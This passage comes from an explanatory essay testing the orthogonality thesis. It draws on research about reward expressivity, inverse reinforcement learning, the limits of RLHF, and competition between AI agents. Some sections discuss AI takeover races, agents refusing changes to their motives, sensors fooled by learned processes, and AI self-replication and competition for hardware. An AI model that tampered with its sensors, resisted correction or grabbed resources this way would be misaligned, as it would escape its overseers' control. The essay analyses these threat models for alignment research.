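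Error-incoherence also rises with ability in some cases. If an agent passes a single test with probability $p$, its squared error is $1-p$ on average, of which $(1-p)^2$ is bias and $p(1-p)$ is variance. Its error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, is therefore $p$. An agent that passes nine times out of ten scores 0.9, and one that always fails scores 0. This may explain some of the differences between models, but it doesn't explain why long attempts are more incoherent than equally successful short ones.

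An agent with a stable goal can also fail inconsistently. Suppose an agent wants to make all 400 people on a difficult switch panel content, and it uses a partly random search method. On every run it might satisfy about 390 of them, each time with a completely different arrangement of switches. An observer could tell that the agent had the same aim each time by counting the contented people, but not by comparing the arrangements. A multiple-choice question offers no such count, so an agent that badly wants the right answer but has to guess looks the same as one that doesn't care.

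## Goals that are hard to express, infer or convey

An observer can tell what the agent at the switch panel wants by counting the contented people, but only if the observer thinks of counting them. Passing a goal from one agent to another raises a similar problem. A developer has to put the goal into a form that training can use, and a machine that learns by watching people has to work out what they were trying to do.

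This difficulty doesn't threaten the orthogonality thesis, but it could affect which agents people build. It helps predict those agents' goals only if some goals are harder to express, infer or convey than others.

### Tasks that no reward can express

In reinforcement learning, a developer usually conveys a goal through a reward function that scores single steps. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a developer can convey this way to a learner that maximises reward, if the reward for a step can't depend on anything that happened earlier. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of courses of events. They proved that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no such reward function captures.

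One of their examples is "always move in the same direction". Suppose a robot moves around a grid, and the floor is slippery enough that any policy may take it to any square. Alice accepts four policies: always left, always right, always up and always down. "Always left" is optimal only if left is a best move in every square, and the same applies to the other three directions. If all four policies are optimal, then every move is a best move in every square, so a robot that wanders aimlessly earns as much reward as one that keeps its direction.

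The same thing happens with a simple fairness goal. A robot goes back and forth between Ann's room and Bob's, and at each stop it either serves tea or doesn't. Its owner wants Ann and Bob treated alike, so the robot should always serve both or never serve either. Let $a$ and $b$ be the extra rewards for serving tea in Ann's room and in Bob's.

1. If serving both is optimal, neither $a$ nor $b$ can be negative.
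2. If serving neither is also optimal, neither $a$ nor $b$ can be positive.
3. Both are therefore zero, and serving only Ann is just as good.

An owner who wanted exactly one of them to get tea, no matter which, would fail for the same reason. Abel and colleagues use a task of this form, in which an agent with two actions and two states must take a different action in each state.

Some tasks become expressible if the owner relaxes the standard. Any reward that makes all three ways of serving at least one person optimal also makes it optimal to serve nobody. But if the acceptable policies only have to beat the unacceptable one, the owner can give a reward of 1 per cup. To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small worlds, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the worlds, some of the sets were inexpressible.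 The share of inexpressible sets tended to rise as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Alice can use a polynomial-time algorithm to check whether a suitable reward function exists and, if it does, to find one. The problem is NP-hard if the rewards may take only finitely many values. Alice also has to know which world Bob will be in, because some tasks can be expressed in each of two worlds but not by any single reward function that works in both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that Abel and colleagues prove their main result with counterexamples. It instead examines three whole classes of tasks, which involve several objectives, attitudes to risk, or what the agent could do as well as what it does.

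How hard a task is to express therefore depends on its form, since treating people alike and treating them differently were equally inexpressible. The limit comes from the reward signal, not the agent. If the reward can take one past action into account, the owner can give 1 whenever the robot repeats what it did at its last stop. At most, this suggests that developers who use simple rewards will find it easier to train an agent to do separate good deeds than to treat people consistently.

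### Many rewards for one behaviour

A developer who can't write a goal down may be able to demonstrate it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches an agent and tries to infer the agent's reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and found there are usually a great many. They always include the function that is zero everywhere because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal for an agent that gets no reward whatever it does. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the data don't justify the choice.

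Two rooms are enough to show what an observer can and can't learn. Suppose a robot can stay where it is or cross between a workshop and a garden, and it discounts later rewards by 0.9 per step. Whenever it is in the garden it crosses to the workshop, and then it stays there. Here are three reward functions that explain this:

| Step | Likes being in the workshop | Likes arriving, dislikes leaving | Indifferent |
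|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the workshop | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross to the garden | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Cross to the workshop | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Stay in the garden | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from the garden, the first robot earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 10$. The second earns 10 at once and nothing afterwards. Their totals match because the second reward function comes from the first by potential shaping, which gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

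$$R'(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

$\Phi$ is 10 for the workshop and 0 for the garden. Over an infinite sequence of steps, all the added terms cancel except $-\Phi$ of the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. At this discount factor, liking the workshop and liking to arrive there are in effect the same goal. The indifferent robot has a different goal, because it would be just as happy in the garden.

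The observer can learn more if the robot makes mistakes. Suppose it sometimes takes the worse action, but does so less often when more is at stake. An indifferent robot would then stay and cross equally often, so the observer could rule out indifference. But each column of the table has four rewards, and the observer has only two frequencies, one for each room. This leaves the two values of $\Phi$ undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for error-prone agents of a known type, the number of undetermined values always equals the number of states. They also proved that watching the agent in two sufficiently different worlds, or sometimes with two different discount factors, determines the reward function up to a constant. In the two-room world, two discount factors are enough.

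Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains unknown for many types of data, assuming an unlimited supply:

| What the observer sees | What can change without affecting the data |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that leaves the optimal actions the same |
| The policy of an error-prone agent | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action |
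| Error-prone comparisons of whole courses of events | Shaping that treats all starting states alike, and rewards for steps that can't be reached |
| Error-prone comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |

Perfect comparisons reveal less than error-prone ones, because they show which option is better but not by how much.

According to Skalse and colleagues, most of this ambiguity is harmless if the machine only needs an optimal policy for the same world. In a different world, it can be disastrous. Suppose that pulling a lever takes the robot to either room with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for a pull wherever the robot lands, and another gives 101 for landing in the workshop and −99 for landing in the garden. Both give 1 on average, so they lead to the same behaviour. If someone then repairs the lever so that it always leads to the garden,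 a pull is worth 1 under the first function and −99 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that when rewards can depend on where a step leads, as they can here, the learned rewards could have any average value wherever the probabilities differ between the two worlds.

None of these ambiguities makes one goal harder to infer than another. For error-prone agents, the number of undetermined quantities depends only on the number of states, so a goal of making paperclips is as hard to infer as a goal of curing diseases.

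### Irrational people

The cases so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its rewards into actions. People make systematic mistakes, so an observer of people has to infer how they plan as well as what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person as a reward function $R$, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly and has to find a pair $(p, R)$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

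Any reward function at all can be part of such a pair, because the planner might be one that outputs $\pi$ whatever the rewards are. If the agent in the two rooms were a person, these explanations would all fit:

- She likes the workshop and plans well.
- She wants nothing, and her planner always produces this behaviour.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and never looks beyond her next action.
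- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always picks the action she hates most.
- She hates the workshop and plans as badly as possible.

Observing a person in more environments wouldn't help to infer her goals, since each explanation of her behavior can be extended to cover whatever she does there. A helper that made no assumptions about her rationality could go badly wrong. Whatever policy it followed, under some reward function it would fall short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

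The middle three explanations look contrived, so one might hope that a preference for simplicity would eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it doesn't:

1. Take any pair $(p, R)$ that fits the behaviour, including the true one. Running $p$ on $R$ gives the policy, so the policy's shortest description is at most slightly longer than the pair's.
2. Each of the three contrived pairs takes only a short program to build from the policy. For example, one program takes $\pi$ and returns the planner that always outputs $\pi$, together with a reward of zero.
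3. So for each contrived pair,

$$K(\text{contrived pair}) \le K(p,R) + c,$$

where $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language.

4. Reversing both the planner and the rewards takes another short program. The explanation that she hates the workshop and plans terribly is therefore about as simple as the one that she likes it and plans well.

The proof shows that the contrived pairs are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is more complex. They point out that a realistic account of human planning has to include the exact size of many biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for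 separating wants from mistakes. If the conjecture is wrong, the true pair ties with the contrived ones, so simplicity still doesn't identify it.

People routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about rationality that they didn't learn from observation. Even a weak assumption can rule out a lot. Assuming that people usually get more of what they like than of what they hate would rule out the possibility that the woman hates the workshop, but not the possibility that she wants to do exactly what she does, because then she always succeeds.

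Human values are hard to infer partly because people are irrational, and this obstacle would be the same whatever people valued. If someone with ordinary human biases wanted only paperclips, that goal would be as hard to infer as anyone else's.

### Beliefs that stand in for values

Even a perfectly rational agent's choices don't separate what it wants from what it believes. Suppose Carol thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella costs her 1 unit of utility whatever the weather, and getting wet costs her 8. She expects to lose 1 with the umbrella and 2 without it, so she takes it. Dan thinks rain is twice as likely, but he minds it less:

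| | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cost of getting wet | 8 | 4 |
| Cost of carrying an umbrella in the rain | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost of carrying an umbrella when it's dry | 1 | 1.5 |
| Expected loss with an umbrella | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss without one | 2 | 2 |

Dan will make the same choice as Carol at any scale of costs, because his beliefs and utilities differ from hers in ways that cancel out. In general, let $P(w)$ be an agent's probability for a state of the world $w$, and $U(a,w)$ its utility if it takes action $a$ in that state. Choose any positive function $f$ and set

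$$P'(w) = \frac{P(w)\,f(w)}{Z}, \qquad U'(a,w) = \frac{U(a,w)}{f(w)},$$

where $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The factors of $f$ cancel, so every action's expected utility is the old one divided by $Z$, and the best action stays the same. If both agents then update on the same evidence, and agree about how likely that evidence was in each state, their choices continue to match.

Some critics use this duality to argue against the orthogonality thesis. More intelligent agents presumably have more accurate beliefs, so beliefs aren't independent of intelligence. If one can trade beliefs for utilities without changing behaviour, the critics argue, utilities probably aren't independent of intelligence either.

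The trade is too limited to support that conclusion. Because $f$ is positive, it can change how much weight an agent gives to different states of the world, but not its preferences within any of them. If an agent prefers paperclips to staples in every state, no choice of $f$ will make it prefer staples. Even if intelligence fixed an agent's beliefs completely, so that its behaviour revealed its utilities up to irrelevant constants, those utilities could still be anything.

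The critics also describe a more radical trade, in which all agents want the same thing, "the good", but disagree about what is good. A paperclip maximiser would then have the unusual belief that paperclips are good. But if no observation counts as evidence for or against this belief, becoming more intelligent gives the agent no reason to change it, and the belief works exactly as a goal does. The critics reply that real minds may not divide neatly into beliefs that reflection changes and values that it doesn't. That may be true, but it is a claim about minds that the duality doesn't establish.

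### Talking until everyone agrees

Agents that can talk don't have to rely on watching each other. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation and studies how long it has to be. The model has $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ objectives, each of which gives a score between 0 and 1 to every state in a set of up to $D$ states. The agents have different partial information about which state they are in, and may have started with different probabilities for the states. They take turns announcing the score they expect for each objective, and revise their expectations in response. They agree once, with probability greater than $1-\delta$, all pairs of agents have expectations within $\varepsilon$ of each other for all objectives at once.

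Nayebi proved that in some cases, however cleverly the agents communicate, they have to exchange at least about

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, leaving out a constant. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should settle on a small set of objectives.

The formula gives much smaller numbers than this conclusion suggests. For two agents, ten objectives and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it gives about 270 bits. For a million objectives, it gives about 27 million bits, or 3.3 megabytes, which is the size of a photograph. Because the number of bits is proportional to the number of objectives, it becomes prohibitive only if there are astronomically many objectives. Nayebi's own example has roughly one objective for every state. In a world of 300 yes-or-no facts, that would mean $2^{300}$ objectives, which is more than any brain could store, so nobody has values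 like that.

He also gives a method that always reaches agreement, within a number of messages proportional to

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}.$$

The first term is for reaching a common prior, a shared set of starting probabilities. As long as the agents disagree, at least one of them is sure to learn something within a few rounds of announcements, and after enough rounds their beliefs fit a common prior. They then use a method that Aaronson published in 2005. The communication this method needs doesn't depend on the number of states. Announcing only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of an exact expectation doesn't change the formula.

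The number of states, $D$, is therefore a problem mainly for agents that start with different probabilities. Nayebi proved that dependence on $D$ is unavoidable, but only for conversations in which no single bit is very informative and the agents build a common prior in one particular way. The lower limit is then about $MN^2(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$, where $\nu$ measures how far apart their starting probabilities are, so $D$ matters less when those probabilities are closer.

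Agents with limited computing power do much worse in Nayebi's analysis. They estimate one another's expectations by sampling, and if their probabilities differ by only $\nu$, they may need about $1/\nu$ samples to notice. A disagreement about something that happens once in a billion cases would take about a billion samples to find. Nayebi infers that some exploitation of badly specified rewards is inevitable in large worlds, and recommends concentrating on the situations where safety matters most. The robot with two buttons had the same trouble with rare events. But this limit applies to agents that rely on sampling, and a person who already knows about a rare danger can tell the agent about it.

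He also calculates that two such agents with a common prior, a single objective and very loose standards might need around $10^{10^{13}}$ steps to agree. This is an upper bound for one method, so it shows that the method is impractical, but not that agreement must take that long.

A more basic question is whether this model is about conveying goals. All the agents use the same scoring function for each objective, and those with limited computing power can look up its value for any state. They disagree about which state they are in, or how likely each state is. This resembles two doctors who both want the patient to recover but disagree about the diagnosis more than it resembles a person explaining human values to a machine that has never had them.

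In Nayebi's formula the content of a goal does matter, because having more objectives means exchanging more bits. On this measure, a paperclip maximiser with one objective is easier to align with than a person who cares about a hundred things. But the number of objectives depends partly on how one describes them. If the agents have agreed how to weigh the hundred things, they can combine them into a single score and discuss only that. This doesn't always shorten the exchange, because the combined score may depend on many more states. Ten objectives that each depend on a different set of 1,000 states give $10^{30}$ combinations of states. A shared concept can also shorten the exchange greatly, just as a short pointer could pick out human values for an agent that already had a good model of people.

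### The trilemma of human feedback

A stronger claim about human values comes from Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. They discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which the reward model learns to score a language model's answers from people's comparisons of them. Sahoo and colleagues argue that no such system can have all three of the following properties:

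- Representativeness: the system's estimate of how much people value its policy, averaged over a diverse population, is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth.
- Tractability: training takes only a polynomial amount of data and computation.
- Robustness: the policy stays acceptable with probability at least $1-\delta$ when circumstances change or someone interferes.

For $\varepsilon$ below 0.01 and $\delta$ below 0.001, they state that a system for the whole world needs at least about

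$$\frac{\kappa \cdot 2^{d}}{\varepsilon^2\, n\, \delta}$$

operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. The main text doesn't derive this formula or define $\kappa$. It also has $n$, which elsewhere in the paper is the size of the population, in the denominator, so the supposed minimum gets smaller as the population grows.

The exponential seems to come from counting contexts. If $d$ yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are $2^d$ situations, and the paper's ideal policy has to do as well as possible in the worst of them. Sahoo and colleagues note that finding the worst case is NP-hard in general. But an agent doesn't necessarily have to examine all $2^d$ situations to cope with them. If it wants every lamp on the switch panel lit, the rule "flip every switch that is off" works from any of the $2^{100}$ starting settings.

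The paper's formal definitions are also much less demanding than its ideal policy. They ask for an average over people and a probability over circumstances, and anyone who can draw random samples can estimate both:

1. Suppose each person rates a policy between 0 and 1. About 18,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average rating to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion.
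2. If a policy passes about 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 times, however many possible circumstances there are.
3. Using a new group of people for every test would take about 55 million ratings. That is far more than the 1,000 to 10,000 that Sahoo and colleagues report for current systems, but the number doesn't grow with $d$.

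This only checks a finished policy, and finding one that passes could still be hard. Random tests also don't protect against an attacker who searches for the one situation where the policy fails. A developer who must withstand every possible attack needs something like the worst-case guarantee, and may not be able to get it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that their "complexity sketches rely on worst-case reasoning that may overstate the costs" in particular settings. The super-polynomial claim therefore depends on requiring good behaviour in the worst case and on assuming that the situations have no structure to exploit.

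A company that wanted its factories to make paperclips under every possible form of sabotage would have to search the same $2^d$ situations. Only the need for representativeness depends on what the goal is, because a goal that refers to many people's wishes requires asking some of them. By the estimate above, that means surveying about 18,000 people for each policy.

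## Whether some goals lose out in competition

A company that surveys 18,000 people before every change of policy will move a little more slowly than a rival that asks nobody. The delay does very little harm unless the two compete for the same customers, in which case it could put the company out of business. Such failures would not refute the orthogonality thesis, but to predict what the surviving agents will want, we need to know how large such handicaps are and how much a small one matters.

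### The 95 per cent test

Christiano took up this question in the discussion below Arbital's article on the orthogonality thesis. Some readers were 99 per cent confident in the thesis, which he thought was far too high. He asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" paperclip maximiser must also be efficient, or only has to succeed given enough computing power. The only robust argument he saw for the thesis concerns agents with unlimited computing power and has no bearing on efficiency.

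Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, asymptotic equality, which requires the agent's relative efficiency to approach 100 per cent as agents become more sophisticated. An agent that always uses a twentieth of its computing power to maintain its goal passes Yudkowsky's test however large it grows, but never meets Christiano's standard. If it instead uses a fixed amount of computing power regardless of its size, it eventually meets both as it grows.

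Christiano would have called orthogonality no more than "very likely" even if the standard were only 50 per cent efficiency. He also pointed out that the test has to work for any goal, not just paperclips, and he thought human values were much more likely to fail it than paperclips were. He therefore regarded most plausible failures of orthogonality as bad news.

He then roughly estimated the effect of a 5 per cent handicap. In his model, two projects race, and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity is its efficiency multiplied by a random factor for luck. This factor is log-normally distributed with a spread of a factor of 2, so about two-thirds of projects end up between half and double the typical productivity.

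1. On a logarithmic scale with base 2, each project's luck has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference in luck between two independent projects has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$.
2. A project with efficiency $e$ relative to its rival starts the race $\log_2 e$ away from level, which is a negative number if $e$ is below 1.
3. Its chance of winning is therefore

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\log_2 e}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

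where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $x$.

With $e = 0.95$, the chance is 48 per cent. With $e = 0.5$ it is about 24 per cent, and a project that is a tenth as efficient as its rival wins about once in a hundred races. Taking his other views into account, Christiano guessed that the overall loss from the 5 per cent handicap might be tenths of a percentage point, which he called "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic". He said he hadn't thought about it much in quantitative terms.

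This result depends on luck being so important. Christiano noted that a handicap matters more if productivity varies less, if luck averages out over time, or if more projects take part. The same formula shows how much more:

| Efficiency relative to the rival | One race, luck varies by a factor of 2 | One race, luck varies by a factor of 1.1 | Average over 100 rounds, factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
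| 99% | 50% | 47% | 46% |
| 95% | 48% | 35% | 30% |
| 50% | 24% | Under one in a million | Under one in a million |

In a single race between 100 otherwise equal projects, the 5 per cent handicap lowers a project's chance of winning from 1 per cent to about 0.83 per cent, a loss of about a sixth. With only two projects, the loss is about a twenty-fifth.

Handicaps can also compound. Suppose two agents start at the same size and turn whatever matter they control into more of themselves, but one grows 5 per cent more slowly. After the faster agent has doubled ten times, it is only 1.4 times as large as the other. After about 177 doublings, enough to grow from one kilogram to the mass of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, it would be about 450 times as large. If the handicap were one part in a million, the difference by then would be about 0.01 per cent. A 5 per cent handicap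 can therefore decide a race between growing agents, but they would run out of matter before a handicap of one in a million became important.

Christiano worried more in practice about people misjudging the size of a handicap. He thought it was easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10 per cent as effective as another when it is really 0.0001 per cent as effective. A project at 10 per cent wins the toy race now and then, while one at 0.0001 per cent essentially never does. He therefore preferred to aim for asymptotic equality unless it proved unachievable.

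### Where a handicap could come from

One of Christiano's three examples of how orthogonality might fail is that systems that simply want to reproduce and expand their influence might have a basic advantage. He imagined a powerful agent with many internal processes, some of which are better at spreading themselves than at serving the agent's goal, like departments in a large firm that work mainly to increase their own budgets. An agent that wants paperclips has to keep such processes in check. An agent that only wants influence might save some of that effort by letting competition change its character. Christiano also allowed that any competent agent might need this effort, in which case the influence-seeker would save less.

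The standard reply to such arguments is that an agent can do as a means whatever its rival does as an end. A paperclip maximiser with no curiosity will still study electromagnetism if that leads to more paperclips. Anyone who predicts that it will lose to more curious agents is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than it does, but an agent at least as clever as its critic would already be using that method. As the example of the probes and the titanium cart showed, the final goal adds very little to a long plan.

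Arbital adds that an agent wouldn't build helpers with a different goal just to save a little computation. Suppose an agent that wants flourishing lives can build either helpers that share its goal or helpers that use 5 per cent less computation but keep everything they gather. It will build helpers that share its goal, because the others are useless to it.

That explains why the agent wouldn't create such a rival on purpose, but somebody else might, or one might arise by accident. The reply also concerns planning, whereas Christiano's example concerns keeping a large mind under control. Planning for paperclips could be as easy as planning for influence even if self-control added an overhead of 5 or 50 per cent. Any such overhead would count against strong orthogonality, because Yudkowsky's definition of tractability includes only the search for external actions.

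Another of Christiano's examples is goals that are functions of an agent's sense data. He suggested that optimising sense data might be a core feature of some useful algorithms, and that redirecting those algorithms to anything else might take a constant fraction of the agent's resources. According to Arbital, he takes this seriously because an agent may be unable to supervise its own internal retraining adequately unless its goal is something it can sense directly. A robot can easily check whether its camera shows more paperclips than before, but it takes extra work to check that the paperclips exist and that no part of the robot has learned to fool the camera.

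This handicap would affect nearly every goal that people care about, as well as the goal of making paperclips. If the extra work took 5 per cent of the agent's computing power at every scale, the agent would barely pass Yudkowsky's test and would fail Christiano's.

The remaining example is about storage and communication inside the agent. Orthogonality seems to require large amounts of computation that stay the same whatever the goal. Christiano thought that behaviour at some level of organisation might instead have to reflect the goal, so that agents with more complex goals would do at least slightly more work. He considered a system that devotes a billionth of its storage to its goal. A part of that system with a gigabyte of storage would hold one byte of goal content on average, so the goal couldn't guide much of what happens at smaller scales.

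A pointer such as "whatever is written in the envelope over there" can replace a long goal, but it may still be longer than the simplest goals. How much this extra length matters depends on the size of the smallest part of the agent that has to represent the goal. A 20-bit pointer takes up 2 per cent of a part that holds 1,000 bits, but only one 400-millionth of a part that holds a gigabyte.

Christiano did not estimate the size of any of these three disadvantages. He thought the fact that nobody really understands such systems mattered more than whether any of his examples was right.

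### Copying a rival's strategy

In some two-player games, such as noughts and crosses, having an extra move on the board never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in these games, because the first player could make an arbitrary move and then "steal" that strategy. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied this idea to competition over the long-run future. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with the wrong values could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much "flexible" influence, meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want.

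If the assumption holds, goals hardly matter until the competition is over. An agent that wants happy people and an agent that wants paperclips would both build factories, do research and defend themselves, and would differ only in what they finally did with their resources.

Impatience is one exception that depends on the goal. Suppose two agents have 100 units of wealth each, and one immediately spends half of its wealth on pleasure. It now has a third of the remaining wealth instead of half. If both then invest equally well, its share stays at a third. Christiano described this as a one-time advantage for the more patient agent that doesn't change the basic dynamics. In the comments, the computer scientist Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value. Wei Dai also distinguished gaining influence from getting a good outcome,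 since some opportunities may be gone by the time that influence is secure.

Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, describes other exceptions. He sets aside the difficulty of giving an AI good values and asks whether the values themselves would be a disadvantage. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a strategy that requires lying and stealing. If the most competitive strategy involves a great deal of suffering, an agent that hates suffering sacrifices something it values by using it, while its rival does not. An agent that cares about fragile human bodies has to defend them. An agent that doesn't mind what its descendants value can avoid the effort of making them share its goals. It may also be easier to persuade people of some values than others.

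These are all disadvantages for an agent with human values, but a member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that the strategy-stealing assumption could also fail in that agent's favor. For example, people may prefer to trade with an agent that never lies.

Carlsmith is most worried about what he calls locust-like values, which are satisfied by growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. An agent with these values might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. A paperclip maximiser would rather make the galaxy into paperclips. Two paperclip maximisers, or a paperclip maximiser and a utilitarian, could agree to slow down and waste less, but a locust-like agent would have no reason to join them because it wants to burn the galaxy.

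A patient agent can imitate a locust for most of the race. It can burn as much as the locust does while unclaimed galaxies remain, then use resources for its own goals once they can no longer affect the outcome. Its only unavoidable handicap is that its probes have to carry a description of what to do afterwards. If this slowed a probe by one part in a billion, the probe would be ten light-years behind after travelling ten billion light-years. The nearest large galaxy to ours is about 2.5 million light-years away, so such a gap would rarely decide who arrived first. In an endless universe any handicap would eventually be decisive, but the expansion of our universe puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach.

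The locust does better if it can take galaxies from their owners, because the patient agent would then have to keep putting resources into weapons after the race was over. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in space, and Carlsmith is wary of confident claims that defenders would. His figure of 1 per cent is only an illustration.

These disadvantages do not count against strong orthogonality, because a person would face the same ones if Yudkowsky's aliens paid them to make people happy without ever lying. But the disadvantages still affect which agents we should expect to find after a long competition.

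### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted in April 2026, argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals involve intelligence and preserving options have a systematic advantage. It accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. It concludes that if there is a final winner, its goal will be more intelligence, rather than human morality or paperclips. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that what begins as a means becomes an end under selection.

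According to the essay, a paperclip maximiser has to do several things that such a rival doesn't. It has to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its understanding of physics changes, and keep treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering that it acquired the goal by accident in training. It also has to refuse changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. The essay calls this added burden an "alignment tax" and suggests that it could make the agent lose a ruthless race.

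The essay gives no figure for this tax. In the example of the two growing agents, a handicap of nearly 0.6 per cent in growth rate would leave the paperclip maximiser half as large as its rival after 177 doublings. An agent with a thousand-byte goal and a 100-gigabyte mind might well have a smaller handicap, but it could have a far larger one if it had to consult the concept of a paperclip in every decision. Nobody has built such agents and compared them.

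A rival that pursues intelligence or influence would also have to do some of the same computation. An agent that wants more intelligence has to decide which of the many ways to become more intelligent count. One that wants to extend its own influence has to decide which of its copies and descendants are still itself. Only something that spreads without representing any goal, as a bacterium does, avoids such questions.

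In the comments, a reader objected that the essay was attacking a claim the thesis doesn't make. The reader said that both forms of the thesis are about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch, and that competition will obviously produce some goals more often than others. The essay's author replied that the dispute was over the strong form's claim that intelligence and goals are independent. The reader was right about Arbital's wording, which compares an agent with its goal and not with its rivals. But Yudkowsky's 95 per cent test compares the paperclip maximiser with every other agent. If an agent that wanted intelligence for its own sake were reliably twice as efficient as any possible paperclip maximiser, the thesis would fail that test.

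Readers also questioned whether competition favours intelligence. One pointed to ants, which are very successful without being clever, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than they could adapt. Another reader noted that thinking takes energy, so competition tends to remove any intelligence whose benefits don't outweigh the energy it uses. On this view, the eventual winner might be a probe just clever enough to copy itself. Carlsmith doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

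The essay's main evidence is human history. Evolution gave people a drive to explore the next valley, and they went on to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang. This is a good example of a drive that broadened as intelligence grew. But the essay's examples also include birth control, monasteries and people who ruin their lives over chess. Humans became the dominant species on Earth while wanting many things that promote neither reproduction nor intelligence, which suggests that competition can leave a lot of room for other goals.

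*No Strong Orthogonality* lists observations that would count against its thesis. They include models that preserve their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts, and agents with narrow goals that routinely beat agents that optimise for intelligence. Researchers could test for both, at least in simple environments.

### Copying errors

An earlier essay, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, argues that small changes would eventually turn an agent with any goal other than its own survival and reproduction into one that promotes them. It compares such a goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which a skilful person can keep upright for a while but which a puff of wind will eventually knock over for good.

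For this to happen, goals have to change when agents copy themselves. Living things make errors when they copy their genes, and a human child typically has dozens of new mutations. A machine can copy data much more accurately. Suppose it keeps nine copies of an 8,000-bit goal, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the next check. If the errors are independent and the machine corrects every bit by majority vote, the goal changes only if the same bit flips in at least five copies. The chance of this is about one in $10^{24}$ per check, and the nine copies take up only 9,000 bytes.

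Majority voting protects the text of a goal but not the agent's interpretation of it. It also offers little protection if the goal is spread across the parameters of a neural network that keeps learning, because every update changes those parameters by design. And Christiano's self-spreading processes can start without a copying error. The pencil is therefore a poor analogy for a machine that keeps its goal in a file, though it may fit one that doesn't.

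Selection also needs agents that multiply according to how well they compete. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that organisms value survival because they must constantly take in resources to maintain themselves. It argues that AI systems have no such drive, so they don't value survival or growth at the expense of others. This is a reason not to assume that an AI starts with an animal's values, but it doesn't settle what would happen if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete for hardware, since the first organisms had no evolutionary history either. For now, people decide which systems to copy, and they mostly choose the ones they find useful.

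*Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for signs of such values in language models. The researchers scored possible outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. They also scored outcomes in which the AI reproduced for evolutionary fitness, multiplying the reproductive benefit by how similar the new systems would be to the original. They measured how closely a model's preferences among the outcomes followed these scores. Larger models had a strong aversion to coercive power, which rests on physical force. The researchers call the study preliminary, but they think such measurements can reveal subtle tendencies, such as an interest in preserving one's own values. The experiment measured what models prefer, so it can't show whether those preferences would help or hinder them in competition.

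### When an agent's concepts change

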